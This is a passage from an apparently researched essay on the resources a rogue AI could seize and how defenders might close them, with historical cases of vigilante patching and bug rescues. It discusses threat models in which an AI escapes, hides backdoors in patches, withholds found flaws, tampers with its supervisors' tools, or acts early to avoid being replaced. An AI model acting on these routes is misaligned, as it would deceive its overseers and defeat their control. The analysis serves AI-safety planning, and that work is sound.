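An aligned AI that tried to claim people in this way would also face a moral objection, because it would be manipulating them, which is what it was supposed to prevent. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace suggests that AI systems might spread their values gradually instead of waiting until they can take over the world. Grace worries that powerful attempts to change human values could come well before a takeover was possible, and that at worst people could effectively lose everything they value. A campaign by an aligned AI to win over the public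 first would be one of these attempts, and the public would have only its developer's word that it was aligned.

An aligned AI can try to make people harder to manipulate by informing them, rather than by winning them over itself. It could explain how a common scam works, or show someone how to check whether a message really came from their bank. Winning people over would protect them only from the AI's rivals, while this knowledge protects them from anyone who uses the same trick, including human criminals and the AI itself.

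Being informed and being manipulated can feel the same. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely related to whether people thought the persuader had lied, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An aligned AI's word that it was only informing people would therefore be weak evidence. It would have to give its information openly enough for outsiders to check whether it was accurate and what it left out.

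### Protecting people

Information fades as well. None of the experiments above measured how long a warning lasts, but opinions offer a rough guide. Suppose an aligned AI warns each person at an average rate of w times a month, and warnings wear off at a rate f. The share of people who are protected at any time settles at

w/(w + f)

GPT-4o's effect on opinions fell to about 39% of its initial size in a month, which gives f ≈ 0.94 per month. The fall to 14% in about ten months gives a lower rate, f ≈ 0.2, probably because most of the fading happens early. Keeping 80% of people protected requires w to be four times f, which means a warning every eight days at the faster rate and every five or six weeks at the slower one. Even these warnings would be enough only if each one works fully at first and people don't start ignoring the warnings, as METR's staff ignored spurious error messages.

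Labels seem to offer even less protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that an AI had written a message didn't make the message less persuasive. In the scam study, three popular automatic filters detected none of the trust-building conversations. A friendly chat contains nothing to flag until the request for money arrives. The AI companies' own safeguards against their models posing as human failed after a single instruction.

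Messaging platforms could limit how fast and how much an account writes. No other measure in these experiments clearly reduced AI persuasion. It cut the AI's effect by about 4 points, leaving the AI as persuasive as a coached debater, and it would keep working as long as platforms enforced it. A limit might do less against scams, since the AI in the scam study sent short messages after human-like delays and still gained more trust than its human counterpart.

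*Identity checks* make it more expensive to approach people under false names, but perhaps not by much. Scam organisations told Gressel and colleagues that they paid $70 to $100 for a social media or dating profile, often set up with somebody's identity documents. The average investment scam reported to the FBI in 2025 took about $118,000, enough to pay for more than a thousand such profiles. Checks would have to be much stricter to discourage anyone, and would then also shut out honest people without the right papers.

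An *AI adviser* could check claims during a conversation. People can't easily look up 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, but an AI can, and if it is there when its user has to decide, the user doesn't need to remember a warning. How much it would help is still a guess, because nobody tested one in these studies. If the adviser were itself misaligned, it would already have the trust that a rogue AI would otherwise have to win from its users.

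*Second approvals* don't depend on memory either. Like a second barrier around a computer system, a second approver helps less if the same false identities convince both people, or if one approves whatever the other has approved. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded to the AISI incident by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. Their advice is expert opinion rather than a tested result, and is easier for a company to follow than for a small open-source project with one maintainer. A pensioner moving her own savings usually has no second approver unless her bank or a relative acts as one.

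## How earlier AI systems could claim or close these resources, and where that stops

An aligned AI can keep a rogue AI off a badly protected server by repairing the server or by taking it over first. Repairing it keeps out all intruders, including the AI that made the repair, so nobody has to trust that AI afterwards. A takeover only changes who controls the server, so it helps only as long as the new controller is trustworthy, secure and willing to stay.

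Taking over many servers also makes them easier to lose together. Suppose a rogue AI would seize a tenth of the world's weakly guarded servers if nobody intervened, and a well-meaning AI claims all of them first. If the claimant has a 5% chance of turning out to be misaligned or falling under an intruder's control, the expected loss drops from 10% of the servers to 5%, but any loss would now include every server. If a tenth of the servers is too few to be dangerous and all of them would be enough, the claim has made things worse. Dividing the servers among several AIs would reduce this risk, though by less if developers had trained those AIs in similar ways, because they might then all fail together.

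Some claims need constant upkeep. For example, an aligned AI that fills a job has to keep doing the work at a price that leaves a rogue AI little profit. Correcting a share price takes less effort because the price stays right until something changes, but the trader then has to guard the profit.

### Work that people can check

Developers may not know whether the AI doing this work is aligned, so controlled systems would do much of it. These systems are most useful where checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, engineers can check a patch whatever the intentions of the AI that wrote it. They can try the attack before and after installing the patch, run the program's usual tests, read the changed lines and ask another company's model to look for mistakes.

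A patch can still contain a flaw that its author hid there on purpose. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in many versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before adding the backdoor. A controlled AI could try the same thing much faster and in many projects at once.

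Suppose an AI writes 1,000 patches and hides a backdoor in five of them, and reviewers have an independent 80% chance of noticing each backdoor. They have a 99.97% chance of noticing at least one. But if they remove only the ones they notice, there is a 67% chance that at least one remains. So one discovery should make them suspicious of everything the AI has written, and rechecking it all will be a lot of work if hospitals have already installed 900 of the patches. If the AI hid only one backdoor, reviewers would miss it a fifth of the time.

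It is harder to check what an AI leaves out. An AI that finds 100 flaws could report 90 and keep the others for later. Developers could plant some flaws as a test, as DARPA did in its contest, but a capable AI might recognise the planted flaws and report them while hiding others. Searching the same code with a different company's model would help more. If the second model finds 40 flaws and the first reported only 20 of them, the first either missed the other 20 or hid them. Engineers can fix those 20 without knowing which. They would still not learn of any flaw that both models missed or hid.

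Checking also fails when the harm comes before the check. An AI with an administrator's password, for example, can do a lot of damage while somebody reads its logs. A system that holds 100,000 machines already has what a rogue AI would want. Controlled systems are therefore much better suited to closing resources than to claiming them. Trading is a partial exception, because a bank can hold the money and let the AI only propose trades.

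### Breaking in to help

For more than twenty years, people have been trying Christiano's worst case with ordinary software, by breaking into vulnerable machines to protect them.

In July 2003 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many owners hadn't installed it when the Blaster worm began spreading through the flaw 26 days later. A second worm, Welchia, followed within a week. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004. Welchia claimed machines in order to close them, and the patch stayed after the worm had gone. But its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic, which disrupted check-in at Air Canada, the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and the system that the State Department used to check visa applicants.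 The author, who is still unknown, acted without permission.

The Hajime botnet, a network of hijacked devices, appeared in October 2016. It competed with Mirai, a criminal botnet, for cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords, and blocked some of the routes Mirai used into the devices it took over. In a message, its author claimed to be a well-meaning hacker, "just a white hat, securing some systems". By April 2017, according to the security company Kaspersky, Hajime controlled nearly 300,000 devices, and researchers had found no code in it for attacking anyone. There were no reports of disruption on Welchia's scale, although blocking connections can stop an internet provider from managing its own equipment remotely.

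Hajime ran only in a device's memory. Symantec pointed out at the time that restarting a device erased Hajime and left the device vulnerable until Hajime found it again. Hajime's author, who had no more authority than Welchia's author, could also have sent every device new instructions at any time, as could anyone who stole the author's means of control.

Early in 2021, hackers broke into thousands of organisations' Microsoft Exchange mail servers and left small programs that would let them return. Microsoft released a patch on 2 March and said about three weeks later that owners had patched or otherwise protected 92% of the vulnerable servers. The patch blocked new break-ins but didn't remove the programs already installed. In April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete these programs from hundreds of American servers without asking the owners. The Justice Department reported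 no damage but warned that the operation had not patched the servers or removed any other malicious software, which left the servers open to another break-in if their owners did nothing.

A larger operation, which the Justice Department announced in January 2025, removed spying software called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Hackers whom the department linked to the Chinese government had used PlugX for years, and one version had kept spreading after they apparently lost interest in it. Anyone with $7 could have taken control of the machines infected with that version by buying the internet address from which it received commands. The French security company Sekoia bought the address in September 2023 and found that 90,000 to 100,000 other addresses were still contacting it every day.

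Sekoia found a command that made the software delete itself, but left each country to decide whether to use it within its borders. In the United States, the FBI first tested that the command would not affect anything else on the computers. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025. The operation permanently deleted the software but did not prevent computers from being infected with it again.

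People who rescue money have usually acted without court approval. In July 2017 a thief exploited a flaw in Parity, a popular kind of wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, to steal about 150,000 ether from three wallets. Volunteers calling themselves the White Hat Group then used the same flaw to empty the other vulnerable wallets they could find. They took about 377,000 ether, worth roughly $80 million, and returned it to the owners in replacement wallets. Parity tried to close the flaw, but its corrected code contained another mistake. In November a user triggered it, apparently by accident, and froze about 514,000 ether that the owners still can't reach.

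The owners were grateful to the volunteers but hadn't consented in advance, and other rescues have been harder to tell from theft. In August 2022 hundreds of people copied a thief who had found a way to empty Nomad, a service for moving money between blockchains. Together they took about $190 million. Nomad offered to let anyone who returned 90% keep the rest as a reward, and about $36 million came back. Some of the people who returned money had probably meant to rescue it all along, and others may have decided to return it after reading the offer. Since 2024 a group called the Security Alliance has offered a better arrangement, in which a project authorises rescuers in advance to move its money to a safe address during an attack.

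Worms written to protect devices without the owners' permission spread quickly. Welchia appeared a week after the worm it was written to remove, and Hajime reached about 70 times as many devices as the FBI cleaned in the PlugX operation. An aligned AI that obeys the law would have to work at roughly the FBI's pace unless owners or governments authorised it in advance, as the Security Alliance's agreement does for blockchains.

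It would also have to repeat the work, since new vulnerable machines appear every day. If thousands of friendly programs were breaking into machines, an administrator who noticed an intruder would have trouble telling whether it was a threat. A rogue AI could pose as one of the friendly programs, and two friendly programs might fight over a server because each mistook the other for an enemy.

### How long defenders have

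Defenders get a head start if the most capable models are available only from companies that control who uses them. Once a developer releases a similar model openly, anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that openly released models trailed the best models by about four months in general capability. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

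Whether that is long enough depends on how fast defences spread. If the number of unprotected systems halves every h months, the share that is still unprotected after a head start of L months is

2^(−L/h)

| Unprotected systems halve every | Still unprotected after 4 months | Still unprotected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

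Only the ratio of L to h matters, so doubling the speed of repairs helps as much as doubling the head start. Developers can lengthen the head start by giving defenders a model before the public, but this helps little if the defenders are slow.

Owners can act quickly in an emergency. They protected 92% of the Exchange servers in about three weeks, which means that the unprotected number halved every five or six days. The formula would leave almost none unprotected after four months, but real repairs slow down once the attentive owners have finished, and the FBI found hundreds of compromised servers among the rest. Other flaws last much longer. In 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j, a component built into a huge number of programs, to remain in use for perhaps a decade or more.

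Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, but their head start may already be over. Epoch AI estimated that the best open model for cybersecurity trailed closed models by six to seven months in October 2026. That would put it roughly level with the closed models of March and April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. Yet by early November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Mythos Preview may have been unusually far ahead of other closed models, which would give defenders a little longer.

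The lag of open models doesn't measure defenders' head start if the dangerous AI is closed. A thief could steal a frontier model's weights on the day its developer finishes training it. The model could also misbehave before anyone outside the company has used it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running at OpenAI, so defenders elsewhere had no head start over them.

AI systems may make early attempts even when they are too weak to succeed. An AI that expects its developer to delete it has little to lose by trying, and *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that an AI may also try too early because it is overconfident or misunderstands its situation. Defenders would learn from failed attempts which resources to protect first, and the failures might frighten governments into acting. A patient AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason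 to try early, so defenders might not get this warning.

### What people would not let an aligned AI do

People may leave some free energy untouched because they don't trust their own AI enough. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of nuclear weapons. The owners of a supposedly aligned AI might refuse to let it secure their weapons systems, hack into an enemy's, or redesign itself to be more intelligent, any of which an out-of-control AI would do without asking.

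Laws and norms would rule out other measures, and some would need implausibly many people to agree. The commenter imagined a case where the only workable defence against "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they overrun the natural world, was to release defensive machines that would also spread everywhere, harming wildlife and crossing borders. The commenter doubted that people would let an aligned AI release these machines, even if it could design them. Similarly, people who could find a way to melt every unapproved GPU on the planet would probably not look for one.

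Christiano expects AI systems to help negotiate and enforce agreements that restrict access to destructive technologies, including powerful AI. Laws can also change to allow new kinds of defence. For example, a 2016 amendment to American court rules made it easier for one judge to authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts. But that amendment took years and covers only one country. An AI that negotiates well might shorten the talks without reducing the time a parliament takes to vote.

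The commenter's last objection is that a misaligned AI may want something no human wants. An aligned AI can fill a job before a rogue one gets it, but it can't stop a rogue AI from removing the oxygen from the atmosphere by doing so first. The defender has to prevent the attack instead, which may be far harder. Protecting a power grid could be much harder or much easier than destroying it. The commenter had no firm view on whether attack or defence is easier in any one field, but expected an attacker to choose the field that most favoured attack.

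This objection is stronger when the misaligned AI can already do enormous damage than when it still has to grow. An AI that has to grow needs servers, money or helpers, and aligned systems can compete for those or protect them with little controversy. For example, no social norm forbids patching a hospital's server when the hospital has agreed. An AI that could destroy a great deal with very few resources is the hard case, because making loose resources scarcer would barely slow it down.

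Someone replying to the commenter argued that if people can use up some kinds of free energy only by doing things that law and custom forbid, this may look a lot like a pivotal act. Where there is no acceptable way to do it, the remaining option is to prevent an equally capable misaligned AI from existing. The same person thought that whether such resources exist is plausibly the main disagreement between those who favour pivotal acts and those who favour reducing risk gradually. They added that AI could advance research enormously without making humanity much less vulnerable, so a sudden disaster would be possible even if AI capabilities grew smoothly, as Christiano expects.

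Some of the dispute comes from the term "pivotal act". A comment on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use it both for gaining control of the world forever and for stopping any other AI from gaining it for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence takes. A worldwide programme of repairs and chip inspections could count as such a system without any single decisive act. But the new term doesn't settle who would authorise the parts of that programme that are now forbidden.

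Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international coordination and a more resilient society would be enough. He also considers drastic alternatives, but thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of them. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AI with general human-level abilities, let friendly AI systems defend the world without humans being able to correct them, or build an enormous defence system after a catastrophe had persuaded everyone it was necessary. Letting AI systems defend the world in this way would also be the largest possible claim on loose resources, because nobody could take anything back if the builders had misjudged the systems' goals.

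The commenter who worried about attackers targeting the weakest point also doubted that ordinary competition would make civilisation secure enough. Great powers that spy on each other have good reason to secure their computers. None of them wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so their rivalry gives them much less reason to prepare for one. Natural epidemics give governments some reason to stockpile vaccines and watch for new diseases, but preparations for influenza might be useless against a disease designed to evade them.

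The same commenter worried that efficient economies break more easily. Companies become more sophisticated mainly to earn better returns in peacetime, and may save money by relying on one supplier or keeping nothing in reserve. Security products can create the same kind of dependence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. If one aligned AI defended most of the world's computers, a similar mistake could affect nearly all of them. Using several unrelated defenders and keeping spare equipment would limit the damage, but would cost more and make the economy a little less efficient.

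### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano set out a more general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), three years before he wrote about free energy. The idea is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can use it for many purposes, as with money or computing power. "Stealing" here means copying, so an aligned AI that saw a misaligned one profit from a mispriced share could trade on the same error for its owners.

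The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both would be certain to win, which is impossible. No such proof exists for competition between AI systems. Christiano linked the assumption to an argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the total.

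If that were true, aligned systems wouldn't have to remove every loose resource in advance. They would only have to compete for resources as effectively as the misaligned AI and start with much more. But the assumption could fail in many ways, and Christiano wrote the essay partly to look for them. The one he found most salient is that people may not know how to align AI, and would then have no equally capable system to do the copying.

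Humans can't adapt every plan that would work for a misaligned AI. One critic objected that such an AI pursues a particular goal rather than influence for its own sake, so its plan may be useless to anyone else. Christiano agreed that this was the substance of the assumption that good plans for shaping the long-run future can be turned into plans for gaining flexible influence. Removing the oxygen from the air is a clear counterexample, because an AI that doesn't breathe might gain from it, but humans wouldn't survive any version of the plan.

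People may also care less than the AI about the distant future. Christiano thought this would give the AI only a one-time advantage. If humans spent half of their 99% on themselves and invested the rest as well as the AI invested its 1%, the AI's share of the invested total would rise only to about 2%. Wei Dai replied in the essay's comments that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the future's potential value. He also wasn't sure that the advantage would come only once. If humans kept spending part of their returns, so that their investments grew by 5% a year and the AI's by 10%, the AI would catch up in about 99 years.

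Dai's main criticism concerned *corrigibility*, the willingness of an AI to let people direct and correct it. A corrigible AI may go along with its user's mistakes, which a misaligned rival then exploits. The user may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to want it copied. Christiano answered that he had broader orders in mind than "start a car company". The user might ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, or to acquire influence that the user could use later. Dai pointed out that Christiano had described much narrower requests in earlier essays, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano replied that those passages were about steps in training, and that the finished AI would know everything misaligned systems knew about which resources were worth having.

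The exchange left some readers confused about what the AI would be obeying. One of them, riceissa, listed six ways a preference could be "short-term", including how far ahead it looks and how much the person has thought about it. The tension Dai describes matters little for patches, because an engineer can check a patch they couldn't have written. It matters much more for a plan that no human can evaluate, because the people in charge would have to either approve it without understanding it or let only the misaligned AI use it.

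Dai argued that the assumption is best understood as a goal, since Christiano is proposing to make it true. The goal is worth pursuing only if it isn't too hard to achieve and would get people most of what they want. Otherwise, Dai said, it would make more sense to seek a large enough advantage to stop misaligned AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to stop it together. Christiano said he had meant an assumption one could use in an argument, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

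He also volunteered another way the assumption could fail. Even if researchers learned how to align AI, some people might hand their resources to a misaligned system because they thought it was a good idea. For instance, a company might let an impressive AI manage its data centre to keep intruders out, which would give the AI control of the chips without it having to break in.

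## Which resources matter most

A defender who can't protect everything has to decide which supply of loose resources to reduce first. The defender can compare supplies by how large each one is relative to what the AI's rivals hold, how easily the AI can turn it into other resources, how fast the AI can get it, how likely the AI is to take it unnoticed, and how much of it the defender can remove in advance.

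The table answers these questions for a rogue AI about as capable as the agents of 2026. The ratings are judgements, but the figures are measured or calculated from measurements.

| | Size compared with rivals | Conversion into other resources | Speed | Chance of going unnoticed | Removal by earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Small: METR's stolen key could rent at most 1 in 32,000 of the world's chips | Moderate: chips run copies, but the copies barely earn their keep | Fast: a stolen key works at once | Fair: METR's thieves lasted three weeks, but somebody usually gets a bill | Partial: spending limits and customer checks help, but one lax provider is enough |
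| Unpatched systems | Large: one operation targeted 1.4 million web domains | Easy: a break-in can yield chips, money or passwords | Fast: software can try many machines at once | Fair: good on neglected machines, poor on watched ones | Partial: repairs last, but new programs bring new flaws |
| Markets and jobs | Small: GPT-5 made $218 from searching 2,849 new contracts | Moderate: money buys most things, but a bank account needs a name | Mixed: a trade takes seconds, a job takes hours or days | Good: paid work looks like anybody else's business | Large: competitors close profitable gaps for their own gain |
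| Persuadable people | Large: Americans reported $17.7 billion in online fraud losses to the FBI for 2025 | Moderate: a helper can pass identity checks, but can give only what they have | Mixed: minutes for a password, months for a business partner | Poor: every failed approach leaves a witness | Small: warnings wear off |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a resource with a poor rating on one question may be useless however good its other ratings are. For example, a large bank balance is useless to an AI that can't get into the account.

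Unpatched systems may matter first because an AI can use them to get the other three resources. But computing power is the only one of the four that an AI can't run without, and it limits how much the AI can do with the others. An AI with a million stolen passwords and a single H100 can use only as many passwords as the copies running on that chip have time for.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting escaped AI systems from public information, describes a hypothetical case in which one resource leads to another. An agent inside an AI company gets extra computing power by making requests that look legitimate. It then uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside servers. Finally, it earns money from bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reports of software flaws, and uses it to pay for more servers.

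### How the order changes with ability

The next table ranks the four kinds of resources by how much halving its supply of each would set back a rogue AI. The ranking is also a judgement, and a shaky one for the more capable systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts don't agree on which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, or how strong they would have to be.

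| Rank | 2026 agents | Equal to human experts, in large numbers | Far beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpatched systems | Computing power | Computing power |
| 2 | Persuadable people | Markets and jobs | Persuadable people |
| 3 | Markets and jobs | Persuadable people | Unpatched systems |
| 4 | Computing power | Unpatched systems | Markets and jobs |

The agents of 2026 are good at breaking into systems but struggle to pass identity checks and keep their copies running. A human partner could pass the checks for them, so people come second. Paid work comes third because the agents would do little better than break even. Computing power comes last only because more of it is already loose than these agents can reach and hold on to, so halving the supply would hardly affect them.

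Computing power moves to the top once an AI can do an expert's job. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, considers such systems in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes that one arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ calculations to train, and needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

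or run 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more chips.

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so on Karnofsky's assumption it could run about ten copies, if they fit in its memory. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million H100s, nearly as many as the world had in mid-2026. A rogue AI with a thousandth of those chips could run 300,000 copies, about as many workers as a very large company has. It might earn a lot of money, but humans would still far outnumber its copies.

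At this level, paid work moves up to second place because clients would accept the AI's work without having to fix it, and the AI could earn more from each chip than it pays to rent it. Unpatched systems fall to last because the AI can pay for chips that no owner will take back, and because defenders would have expert-level AI systems too. The AI would still need a few people to sign contracts.

An AI far beyond human ability could probably find flaws everyone else had missed and ways to make money nobody had thought of. Halving the supply of either would still leave it with more than enough. It would still need chips to run on and, until it controlled enough robots, people to do physical work. But the ranking matters less for such an AI, because it might already have all the computing power it needs in its developer's data centre.

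### What decides a takeover

A stolen key or a single helper might start a rogue AI's growth but leave it far from a takeover. Karnofsky thinks the outcome ultimately depends on how numerous and well-resourced the AI systems are compared with humans. Because humans could switch off the servers, he argues, the AI systems would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies might own it on paper, so the authorities would have trouble seeing the danger. Or it might be a company's data centre, if the systems there could fake the evidence of what they were doing. The headquarters could then grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

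How much loose resources matter in this account depends on how widely people use AI. If people have created huge numbers of AI systems, misaligned ones can mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. If people have kept human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's chips, a single escaped system faces little competition for the rest. It could hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, and start earning money to rent more. Karnofsky describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase he borrows from Carl Shulman, co-author of the essay about Alice.

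Using AI cautiously can leave more resources for a rogue system to seize, while using it widely leaves fewer but puts more AI systems in positions of trust. Christiano suggests that aligned systems could take the jobs an unaligned one might have done, which would reduce the risk of seizure but increase the risk of trusting the wrong systems. That is worthwhile only if the systems really are aligned, or if people can control them well enough.

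Shulman thinks humans could lose to a misaligned AI well before any fighting. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he points out that every tool for controlling an AI, including those for retraining it and inspecting its workings, is software running on a computer. An AI that breaks into those computers can change the tools and keep reporting good results to its developers. Because large server farms are easy to find, the AI may be safer not escaping and staying where it is while people build it more chips and robots. They might discover the problem only when their automated army disobeyed an order.

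An AI might act earlier, for example because it expected a newer model to replace it. Shulman doubts that money would then be enough, because even tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't pay for armed forces as large as a country's. The FBI's fraud total for a whole year is less than that. The AI could use money to hire helpers and begin other plans, but it would need much stronger leverage over governments. It might threaten them with weapons of mass destruction, or offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind in AI, in return for workers and server farms.

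Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that each government might fear that another would accept first. He compared the AI to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire, who were few but won with the help of local groups that already resented Aztec rule. He gave persuasion a smaller role, as one tool among several, because people often resist it.

*Physical force and production* are a resource in their own right. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI would have no body but could control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It could also take over self-driving cars, build robots, and pay or manipulate people. He isn't sure that it would need a physical presence. But it would need one to survive without people, because data centres need electricity and repairs. Shulman says that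 rebuilding industry without human workers would take either enormous facilities or much better technology than we have.

People could therefore lose control long before an AI could do without them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, who thinks human extinction is probably 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control could be only one to five years away. Keeping AI out of weapons might not delay a loss of control by much. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano estimates that less than a year separates a world where AI only does research from one with "killer robots everywhere".

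### Authority that people hand over

In these accounts, people build most of the robots and put AI in charge of them, rather than the AI stealing them. *Delegated authority* is the decision-making power that people willingly give AI systems in companies, governments and armed forces. It could matter more than any loose resource, though it isn't loose in the usual sense, for the same reason that a developer's chips aren't loose to the AI the developer runs on them.

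The control that people have handed to AI systems is central to the kind of AI catastrophe Christiano considers most likely in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. By the time anything goes wrong in this scenario, AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most of the world's code, and would fight any war. People understand the systems' work so poorly that they can judge it only by its results, and they rely on other AI systems to catch bad behaviour.

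A single misaligned AI isn't usually a serious problem in this world, because the others would oppose it or alert people. The danger is that many fail together. Each one has a reason to join a takeover only if it expects the others to join, much as in a human revolt. A war could trigger a takeover by making it harder for people to notice trouble and respond. A few early rebels could also trigger one if the confusion they caused persuaded other systems that humans were losing control. Christiano calls these conclusions speculative and puts the chance of such outcomes at tens of percent.

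Authority can pass to AI systems without anyone planning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a series of small decisions that each save time or money, until a company that went back to human managers would lose to its competitors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about government, where AI systems could take over much of the work of administration, security and justice while citizens kept their votes and oversight boards. A board can question a human official, but it might need another AI to understand an AI's decision.

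The pressure may be strongest in armed forces, where a commander who refuses a faster system could appear to be endangering the country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. There is a good case for this. Americans benefited from human judgement on the Soviet side in 1983, when an officer named Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

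How much force a takeover needs depends on what counts as a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways Bales (2024) thought AI systems could disempower people, which are actively exercising power over them, undermining their ability to get what they want, and playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. The first would probably need some means of coercion, while the last might need only authority that people had already given away and couldn't take back.

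A sceptic could conclude that securing loose resources misses the main route to a takeover, and the difference in scale supports this. An AI that OpenAI trusted to manage all its computing power at the end of 2025 would have controlled about 2,000 times as much as the METR thieves could have rented, without stealing anything. No spending limit or software patch would have stopped OpenAI from giving it that job.

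This is right about AI systems that people already trust with a great deal, but an escaped AI running on a few hundred stolen chips doesn't have that trust, so whether it becomes more than a nuisance depends on what it can seize. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. If so, governments would have to rely more on limiting the resources it can get.

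Loose resources can also make an AI's delegated authority permanent. A company can take a job away from an AI as long as it can still switch the AI off. If the AI can copy itself to servers elsewhere, or break into the computers used to supervise it, the company may lose that option. A flaw in the supervision computers is much more dangerous than the same flaw in a hospital's booking system. In Christiano's scenario, if a few rebelling AIs could quickly seize more chips or weapons, fewer would have to rebel before the rest expected to win.

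Even with these replies, only part of the case for securing loose resources holds. Good security preserves people's ability to take authority back, but they also have to notice that something is wrong and be willing to accept what they would lose by acting. That could be very hard for a country whose army no longer works without AI.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a defender can halve only one of the four supplies and wants a rogue AI to have as few chips as possible after a year. The AI needs a means of getting chips, such as money or a way into somebody's server. It also needs there to be loose chips, which include those it could rent under a false identity. It ends up with as many chips as it has the means to get, up to the number of loose chips that exist.

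The figures here are invented. An agent like those of 2026 could get 600 chips through break-ins, 150 through human helpers and 50 through markets and jobs, or 800 in all. An expert-level AI could get 2,000 through break-ins, 3,000 through human helpers and 20,000 through markets and jobs, or 25,000 in all. In both cases there are 5,000 loose chips.

| Supply the defender halves | Chips held by a 2026-level agent | Chips held by an expert-level AI |
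|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 5,000 |
| Unpatched systems | 500 | 5,000 |
| Persuadable people | 725 | 5,000 |
| Markets and jobs | 775 | 5,000 |
| Computing power | 800 | 2,500 |

The defender should spend the money on patching systems if the threat is the 2026-level agent, because unpatched systems are the easiest resource for that agent to turn into chips. Against the expert-level AI, the defender should reduce the supply of loose computing power. Competition might remove much of that AI's income from markets and jobs, but even if its income halved, it could still afford three times as many chips as it could find.

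A defender who doesn't know which AI to expect can compare how much each measure would reduce the AI's chips. Halving the number of unpatched systems keeps 300 chips from the weaker agent, and halving loose computing power keeps 2,500 from the stronger one. If harm rises in proportion to the number of chips, halving loose computing power is the better choice unless the defender is at least 89% sure of facing the weaker agent. If the percentage reduction matters instead, the figures are 37.5% and 50%, and the threshold falls to 57%.

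The defender should also ask how long the benefit would last. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every nine months. If the defender halved the loose supply and the loose fraction then stayed constant, the supply would return to its old size within a year. Customer checks that cover new chips as companies install them would therefore be worth more than a single search for exposed servers.
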